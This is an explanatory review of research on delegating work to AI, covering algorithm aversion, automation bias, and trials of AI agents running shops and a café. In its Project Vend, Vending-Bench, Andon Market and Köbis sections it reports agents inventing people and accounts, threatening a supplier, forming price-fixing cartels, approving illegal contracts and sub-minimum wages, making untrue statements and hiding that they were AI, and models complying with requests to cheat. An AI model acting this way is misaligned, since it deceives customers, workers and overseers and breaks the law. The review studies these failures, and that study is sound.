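Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The advice was one pound too low. They told half the participants that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of other people. Both descriptions were accurate, since the algorithm averaged those guesses.

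Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their first guess towards the advice, from 0% for ignoring it to 100% for adopting it completely. The average was 45% when the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from people, a small to moderate effect (0.42 standard deviations). They found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast the ranking of pop songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. When researchers in the field predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment, they expected people to favour the human advice.

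The results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Aversion appeared after people had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's participants received a single piece of advice and were not told about the algorithm's past errors.

Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Most people give other people's advice too little weight, so someone who prefers their own forecast to a model's may simply be overconfident. Logg's main experiments avoided this problem by comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from other people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living also relied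 on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

Taking advice is also less of a commitment than delegating. Logg's participants could follow the advice as much or as little as they liked, whereas Dietvorst's had to hand over all ten forecasts or none. In the terms used for AI agents, Logg studied a system that advises and Dietvorst studied one that acts alone. Polls show a similar gap between AI that assists and AI that decides.

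Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review suggest that the task matters too. People relied on friends more than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes, where the only standard is personal taste. On logic problems, people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a person. They still did so after seeing the system make mistakes, so errors do not always produce aversion.

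People have further objections when algorithms make decisions about people's lives. In one experiment, participants who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. This is hard to interpret as bias, because a patient may reasonably expect a doctor to know more. Logg and colleagues make that criticism of studies that compare an algorithm with an expert. Writers have also suggested that people find algorithms dehumanising, or think algorithms cannot treat someone as an individual. If so, improving the accuracy of an algorithm that fires employees would do little to make people accept it.

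### What good news about performance changes

Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes an experiment by Colaiacovo and Koning of Harvard Business School, which tested whether business owners delegate more to AI once they learn that it performs well. The participants were 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. Two-thirds of their firms sold something with a generative AI component, so the sample was already favourable to the technology.

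The founders randomly received either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI handles customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised their estimate of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let AI handle the work alone by about 4 points. Beliefs about performance therefore affect delegation, but founders with similar beliefs still differed widely in what they would delegate. When asked about each arrangement separately, founders gave an average probability of 74% that they would assign the work to people using AI, 42% to people alone and 39% to AI alone.

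The founders were saying what they would do in a hypothetical case, and a few sentences of information are much weaker than months of experience. Even so, something other than expected accuracy influences them. Buteau suggests the reasons are damage to the brand, the difficulty of recovering from errors and the loss of visibility into the work, but the experiment did not test these.

### When the agent becomes an "employee"

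Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation did this. The study then tested whether the practice changes how managers check an agent's work.

Of these managers, 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions, all containing deliberate errors. Everyone got the same documents, and only the stated author differed. A third of the managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, a third that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee.

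Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts. The table compares the "AI employee" and "AI tool" labels in that group.

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with the AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, where 1 is perfect | 0.44 | down 0.07, or about 16% |
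| Managers who requested another review when it could cost them money | 50% | up 22 percentage points |
| Share of responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 percentage points |
| Share of responsibility that managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 percentage points |

Wiles explained the shift with an analogy in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to think Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports a manager's account of this happening at a company with an agent named Kevin. When errors occurred, people asked why "Kevin" had made a mistake. Nobody can discipline or dismiss an agent in a way that matters to it, so blaming it can leave no one with a reason to prevent the next error.

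In organisations with agents on their charts, the label "human employee" did not have the same effect as "AI employee". This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that managers relaxed whenever they delegated to a subordinate.

The evidence is still thin. If about 23% of those who finished the experiment worked in such organisations, the group had fewer than 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The researchers randomised the labels but not the kind of organisation, so these managers may have differed from the others in some other way that affected their responses. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, which makes such a difference less likely but does not rule it out.

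The rise in requests for another review is also less worrying than it sounds. The experiment rewarded managers who asked for one after missing more than half of the errors and penalised those who asked after finding most of them, so managers who checked badly were right to ask. In a real company, though, the second reviewer might be just as inattentive.

Press accounts have overstated the strength of the result. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the drop in error-finding but doesn't mention that it was absent in the full sample. The article also reports that managers in the AI employee group worried more about their jobs and trusted their company's use of AI less. In the March 2026 draft of the research, the link to job worries comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried,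 while the experiment found no effect of the label on worries about job security.

### Accepting work without checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. It can coexist with algorithm aversion, because aversion affects whether people choose to use a machine, while automation bias affects how carefully they check its work once they are using it. A manager could resist an AI agent and then approve whatever it produces once the company installs it.

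Wiles's experiment shows why automation bias is hard to tell from ordinary carelessness. In the full sample, the average accuracy score was 0.48 out of 1 when the documents were attributed to an AI tool, and about the same when they were attributed to a human. Managers, who had 20 minutes for five documents, missed errors in both cases. If the experiment had included only documents attributed to AI, readers could have mistaken all of the missed errors for automation bias.

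Other research suggests that people check AI less well when checking is most needed. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites two such studies. In a 2024 study, workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the AI was less accurate. In a 2021 study, people with a heavy workload checked less, even though the AI's errors meant they needed to check more.

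Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require bias. In their mathematical model, workers decide whether to delegate a task and whether to verify the result by weighing their own costs and benefits, which may differ from their employer's. A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that checking an AI-written invoice takes effort that an employee values at $5. A missed error costs the company $1,000, but the employee suffers only embarrassment equivalent to losing $50.

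If the AI makes errors in 12% of invoices, an employee who skips the check loses an average of $6 (12% of $50), so checking is worthwhile. If a better AI makes errors in only 2%, the employee loses an average of just $1 by skipping the check, so it makes sense to stop. But the company now loses an average of $20 per invoice (2% of $1,000) because the employee no longer catches the errors. The company is worse off with the better AI, even though the employee is neither lazy nor confused.

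The figures are invented and assume that checking catches every error, but they illustrate a result that Huang and colleagues prove more generally. Oversight and the quality of work can both decline even when the AI's own performance improves. They also find that very small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour, so the same agent may improve one employee's work and damage another's. To remove this problem, the employer would have to make checking easier or make missed errors matter more to the person who checks, because telling employees to be more careful would not be enough.

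### What people ask machines to do

The machine may make a mistake, but people may also use it to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this second risk.

The basic task was to report the results of ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a machine. The researchers randomly varied how people instructed the machine.

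| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, with no machine | about 95% |
| A machine, with an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on a set of examples that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. To cheat, people who wrote an exact rule had to tell the machine to report, for example, a six when the die showed a two, while people who turned a dial towards profit could get the same result without stating the lie. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar.

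The dial resembles the way an owner might direct an AI agent that runs a business. An owner who tells the agent to "raise this quarter's profit" sets a goal but leaves the methods open, and so could get misleading advertisements without asking for them. The stakes in the experiment were a few cents and the lie had no obvious victim, which may have made cheating easier than it would be in a firm with customers and regulators. But a firm's profits are a much stronger temptation.

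Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human agents. They found no evidence that people requested more cheating from machines, but the machines were more likely to comply. When the instructions called for outright cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a related experiment on declaring income for tax, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

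A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness reduced cheating by the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. But such a ban only works if somebody has foreseen the particular form of cheating, and a dishonest owner has no reason to add one. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The results about people's instructions do not depend on which model receives them.

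Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result from a game where a group must contribute enough between them to avoid a shared loss. The problem can also arise when people delegate to other people. The same article describes an older experiment in which people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who would give least away. The effect seems to depend on whether delegation lets people benefit from bad conduct while distancing themselves from it.

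These findings complicate the idea of a trustworthy agent, because an agent that does exactly what its owner wants may deserve only the owner's trust. Customers and employees also have to consider what the owner will ask it to do and whether it would refuse.

### Whether aversion is a mistake

In the subtitle of their 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues call the avoidance of algorithms erroneous. They have a strong case for their own experiments, because participants in every group would have earned more on average by choosing the model. Participants also do not seem to have chosen on accuracy alone, because most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human picked the human.

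In the business school experiment, the sample sizes imply that 29 of the 90 people who watched both forecasters did not see the model beat them. These people drew a reasonable conclusion from only fifteen cases, in which luck made the results misleading. But those who did see the model win were also less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The same was true in the larger airline experiment. In a smaller version with 410 people, the effect among those who had seen the model win could have been due to chance.

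Refusing the model could be called an error in these experiments for several reasons. The researchers knew from real outcomes that the model was better. It had one narrow task, and the cases that counted resembled those participants had already seen. The most participants could lose was a bonus. In the 2018 experiments, very large errors were also more common among people who refused the model, so caution was not a good reason to avoid it.

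A business owner considering an AI agent usually has none of these assurances. Suppose an employee makes ten mistakes per thousand decisions, an agent makes two, and each mistake costs $100. The agent saves $800 per thousand decisions. But a 0.4% chance, over those thousand decisions, that the agent does something that costs $200,000, such as wiping the customer records, would cancel that saving. An owner who has watched the agent work well for a few months cannot rule out a risk that small, so refusing to let it act alone may be sensible even though it makes fewer mistakes.

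AI's failures can also mislead people about what it can do. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged AI by what humans find easy or difficult. When an AI failed at something easy for a human, they took this as strong evidence that it was bad in general, and some made worse choices about when to use it. A person who cannot add up a short bill would probably make a poor accountant, but an AI can fail at simple tasks and still do well at hard ones.

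If an agent makes mistakes where nobody expected them, its owner has at least learned that human experience is a poor guide to where the next one will occur. This matters most when the agent can make payments or delete files before anyone checks.

A manager may also avoid an algorithm because of how others will judge him. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. A manager who expects that reaction has good reason to rely on a colleague, even if the algorithm would serve the company better. Evidence that the algorithm is accurate will not change his choice unless it also changes how others would judge him.

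Whether a particular refusal is a mistake therefore depends on what the person is refusing. An owner who lets an agent settle small refunds but keeps it away from the annual budget is not showing algorithm aversion. An owner is probably showing algorithm aversion if they have seen the agent handle refunds better than the staff over many cases, with a firm cap on each payment, and still insist on using the staff because the agent once got a refund wrong.

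## Trials in which an AI system ran a business

The experiments on delegation measured how people react to a machine whose quality the researchers already knew. A few companies have instead tried to measure how well an AI agent runs a whole business, by giving it money and a shop. The best-documented trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, their goal is to build "the safe autonomous organization". They began with a fridge in an office and later opened a shop and a café with human staff.

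### Project Vend, phase one

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

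Claudius could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge when Claudius asked by email. They also acted as its wholesaler without telling it.

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. Most of the errors were basic. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Buying metal cubes and selling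 them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts. When one customer pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The AI also made things up, which was more worrying. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an employee there corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing in its notes about an imaginary meeting where Anthropic's security team explained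 the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not determine what triggered the episode.

Claudius did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused employees' requests for sensitive items or for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but expected better tools, clearer instructions and more capable models to fix most of the faults.

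### Project Vend, phase two

That prediction was partly right. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a shop that had largely eliminated loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then on Sonnet 4.5. It now had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

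One of the most effective changes required Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic. Anthropic compared this procedure to the checklists that human organisations use to avoid repeating mistakes.

A second agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive and named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost more than discounts. If an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20, a 10% discount still leaves a profit of $6, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a loss of $12. Seymour Cash approved nearly nine in ten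 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, though it turned down more than a hundred.

So the generosity mostly shifted to forms that no rule prohibited. Anthropic suspected that the business became profitable in spite of its chief executive, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash and the agent it managed ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which limited how much one could correct the other. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Even a routine progress message from Seymour Cash gave the gap between $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too little.

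Both agents also approved a contract that would have broken the law. An engineer proposed agreeing on a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958, and the agent cancelled the plan. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted a certain way. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this.

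Anthropic also gave the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. They persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the giveaways included a PlayStation 5.

Results improved between the phases, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools, instructions and procedures during the same months. Anthropic also reported that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had learned nothing. But partway through this period, Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff stepped in regularly.

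### The simulated version

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The current version covers a full year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. It also has to deal with failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds and some suppliers who try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money the model holds at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, a figure it calculated rather than measured by having a person play the simulation.

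In a competitive variant, several models run rival vending machines and can email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because competition lowers everyone's profits. The models also began to coordinate their prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut a minimum price it had proposed. According to a brief summary by the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but still earned less than expected.

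An AI system that scores well in the simulation may still run a real shop badly. The simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of, and Andon Labs probably did not include an onion contract or a rigged vote. It also has demand built in, so a simulated machine gets customers if its prices and stock are right. A real shop may sell things that nobody nearby wants at any price that covers the rent.

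A strategy that wins in simulation could also ruin a real company. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports Petersson's observation that more ruthless models made more money in tests, but real firms that fix prices can face prosecution, and real employees can resign. The simulation has one clear advantage: Andon Labs can run it hundreds of times, while it has opened each of its real shops only once.

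### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and rejected students of physics and computer science because they had no retail experience. It also arranged rubbish collection and a security system. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) adds that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

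Luna began on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was running on Claude Fable 5 by July. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Petersson said the company would switch to the best available model as new ones came out. This makes sense for keeping a shop in business, but it means Andon Market is not a test of any one model.

Luna ran the shop strangely from the start. It kept ordering candles. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article drawing on New York Times reporting, describes how Luna bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and how the covers then went on sale in the shop. Goods had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. A mug cost $28, and in September a history of the atomic bomb with a list price of $25 was on sale for $48. Mistakes in the staff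 schedule closed the shop for several days.

Luna predicted a profit within three months. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 by late April and that Luna put the break-even point at about $500 of sales a day. That estimate was too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and Luna paid employees $22 to $24 an hour, or about $184 for one person working eight hours. That leaves about $66 a day for goods, electricity and everything else.

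After five months, $61,186 of the shop's budget remained, according to LobsterBlog, so its account had fallen by nearly $39,000. Revenue was about $20,000, according to etailment. A rough reconstruction suggests that the true loss was larger than the fall in the account.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting budget plus revenue | about $120,000 |
| Balance after five months | $61,186 |
| Spent from the account | about $59,000 |
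| Five months' rent | $37,500 |
| Left for stock, fitting out, wages and all other costs | about $21,000 |

At $23 an hour, $21,000 pays for about six hours of one person's work a day and leaves nothing for the mural or candles, so Andon Labs probably covered some of the rent or wages from other funds.

It also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for using its models. If the published loss also excluded that bill, including it would increase the loss by about half. At $4,000 a month, Luna cost about as much as another full-time shop assistant. An AI manager at that price could still be cheaper than a human one, but only in a business with enough sales to need a manager.

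### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had dismissed a human employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Going by the sequence of events, Luna, the AI boss, played a much smaller part than headlines about an AI system firing somebody suggested.

Luna had written an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal warning, and further ones meant dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and, at that rate, would have reached the first threshold after about four shifts. But Luna had lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the late arrivals. On one occasion the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. The same employee had bought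 snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

Stan reports that Luna had given an employee informal warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but had taken no formal step. Staff at Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for any policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. A person told it that it had already issued warnings, and after more prompting it recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had suggested that a human have the conversation with the employee.

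Luna therefore acted only as an adviser, the lowest of the four grades of authority, and it is unclear how independent its advice was. LobsterBlog, drawing on a report in TIME, claims that Luna agreed to the dismissal only after a manager made clear that he wanted it. A less suspicious explanation is that Luna changed its recommendation because it had learned of the earlier warnings, which were relevant to the decision. Both explanations could be true, and one case is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

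Andon Labs also replayed the situation with seven leading models and published its account as *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. Replays help distinguish a general tendency of AI models from an accident of one conversation. They are less useful for studying the most important fault at the shop, Luna's failure to compile a complete record of the 17 late arrivals, because a model given that record may well recommend dismissal.

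Petersson concluded that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner and that the AI was no more ruthless than a person. The events of July support him. An employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". By September, etailment had counted 27 late arrivals without a warning. One staff member told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop was not making money.

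He is one of very few people who have worked for an AI boss, and he was not afraid of it. But he had protections that most employees of an AI-run firm might lack. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so Luna could not have cut anyone's income on its own.

Luna was lenient, but it was not a safe employer in other respects. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees raised the issue. The magazine Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it hired. Luna had only two or three employees, so nobody can tell from the figures whether sex was the reason, but a human manager would have to explain the difference. Luna also watched staff through the security cameras and changed the handbook after it saw someone looking at a phone during a quiet hour.

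### Andon Café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put another agent, Mona, in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had $21,000 to spend. It set up the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor tables, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The spending included one-off opening costs, as well as 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

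Mona repeatedly got the bread order wrong. On some days it was too large, and on others it was placed too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because Mona had no record of an old order once it no longer fitted into the window.

The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A human manager's wages would also exceed the revenue from ten coffees. The lack of customers, which Mona partly caused, is a more serious problem than the cost of the model.

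Unsold pastries were going to waste during the summer, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese report on the November visit, describes an empty display case and a single item to eat, a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps for a long time at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out. Mona's decision had cut waste almost to nothing, but it had also removed a reason to visit the café. The display case was still empty in November even though Andon Labs had by then moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI.

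### Four kinds of failure

An agent can fail in business because it makes poor decisions, forgets things, deceives people or is deceived. The remedies differ, so it helps to consider them separately.

| Failure | Trials in 2025 | Trials in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Metal cubes sold below cost | A $25 book priced at $48; a café with almost no food |
| Memory | Discounts restored within days of their abolition | A forgotten handbook; orders for supplies the café did not need |
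| Honesty | An invented payment account and an invented meeting | False claims about the shop; price-fixing in simulations |
| Resistance to manipulation | Free goods for persistent customers | A recommendation that changed under prompting from staff |

Skill has improved most, though unevenly. By the end of 2025 an agent with the right software could find a supplier, set a price that included a margin and complete a sale. In 2026 agents obtained permits, dealt with contractors and hired staff. These tasks have clear end points, and an agent can look up how to do them. The agents remained poor at deciding what a business should sell and to whom. Mona's ban on pastries, for example, was a sensible way to minimise waste, but a café needs to maximise profit.

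Judging by the 2026 shops, memory has improved little. Newer models have larger context windows, but a shop that stays open for months will build up more history than any of them can hold, so the agent has to keep notes and remember to check them. Luna had the handbook in storage and found it as soon as somebody asked. A program that counted late arrivals and sent Luna the relevant rule after the third would have solved most of the problem without a better model, just as the compulsory price check helped Claudius.

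Some errors that look like forgetting may come from the model's disposition. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend rather than a shopkeeper. Luna recommended only a warning even after rereading its rules, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. Reminders would do little if an AI manager is disinclined to apply a rule it remembers.

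The evidence on honesty is mixed. The published accounts of later trials contain nothing as bizarre as the blue blazer. But OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists untrue statements by Luna about what it had done in the shop. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence by itself. Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. It told one applicant that it had no face only after he remarked that he could not see it.

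These incidents need different explanations. Claudius's imaginary payment account was a mistake that helped nobody, and better models should make fewer mistakes like it. Forming a cartel in a simulation is a deliberate way to get a higher score. More capable models may be better at finding such strategies, so there is no reason to expect this kind of dishonesty to become rarer as models improve. The Fable 5 result is at least consistent with this, since Fable 5 is newer than the models in Project Vend.

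Project Vend is the only trial in which people deliberately tried to trick the agent over a long period. Claudius gave away less in phase two, but employees could still talk it into absurd decisions, and the reporters emptied the machine. Anthropic had added no new defences against such tricks, so the results are for 2025 models with little protection. A firm could protect itself better by taking such decisions away from the agent. For example, its payment system could reject any price below cost, however persuasive the customer was.

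### Limits of the evidence

Each real trial is a single run, and a handful of shops is far too few to establish how often an AI agent would succeed at running one. Andon Market has one location, one lease and one set of early decisions about stock. In a second run, Luna might have opened a bakery or never ordered candles. Andon Labs itself described the dismissal as "a single event" in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

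The trials also serve as publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon Market a shop with no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it. Petersson has been open about wanting to show the public that AI models are more than chatbots. Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening up its platform to others, which gives it a commercial interest in the idea of AI-run shops. Anthropic sells the model used in most of the trials. These interests can favour unflattering results as well as flattering ones, because an agent that buys 1,000 toilet-seat covers gets more attention than one that breaks even. The best-known incidents are therefore likely to be the funniest ones, and they don't show how often the agents make mistakes.

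Publicity also affects sales. Some people, including the journalists, visit Andon Market because an AI runs it and would not have visited an ordinary gift shop. But customers who came out of curiosity may have bought less than those who came for a gift. The $20,000 of revenue is therefore a poor guide to what the same agent would earn without the publicity.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the work people did. Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000. But Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff, sorts out their pay when Luna cancels a shift, and runs software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company to violations. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna's answers mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs that helped with some things, though Luna's record makes its answers unreliable. Whenever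 people step in to fix a problem, the agent looks more capable than it is. A log of all interventions, with the time each one took, would let outsiders separate people's work from the agent's.

The most important thing missing from these trials is a comparison with human managers. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a boutique that pays $7,500 a month in rent to sell candles and books might have failed under an experienced manager. A fair test would open several similar shops with the same budget and rent, assign them at random to human managers and AI agents, and give each the same amount of paid outside help. Without such a test, the losses at Andon Market and the café show that these agents ran unprofitable businesses, but not how well a person would have done.

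## Measurements of software built by AI

The evidence on software is much stronger than that from Andon Labs' shops, because researchers can compare the same developers before and after they started using AI, across many thousands of recorded changes. In the best-documented cases, output rose considerably without a sudden drop in quality. Researchers know much less about security and long-term maintenance. In several settings, people now check a smaller share of the code.

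Most of the studies count pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other developers can review before somebody merges it into the main version.

### How much people let coding agents do alone

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give some idea of how closely people supervise an agent, while the share of a company's code written by AI does not. In early 2026 Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder.

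Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The trend looks like growing trust, but part of it may have other causes. Anthropic points out that some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who disliked the agent also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

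Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off, and that users approved 97% of the requests that did appear. Most of the requested commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

Anthropic tested how carefully people check approval requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer protecting her own files might be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic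 check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that requiring a person to approve every action offers little protection when there are many actions.

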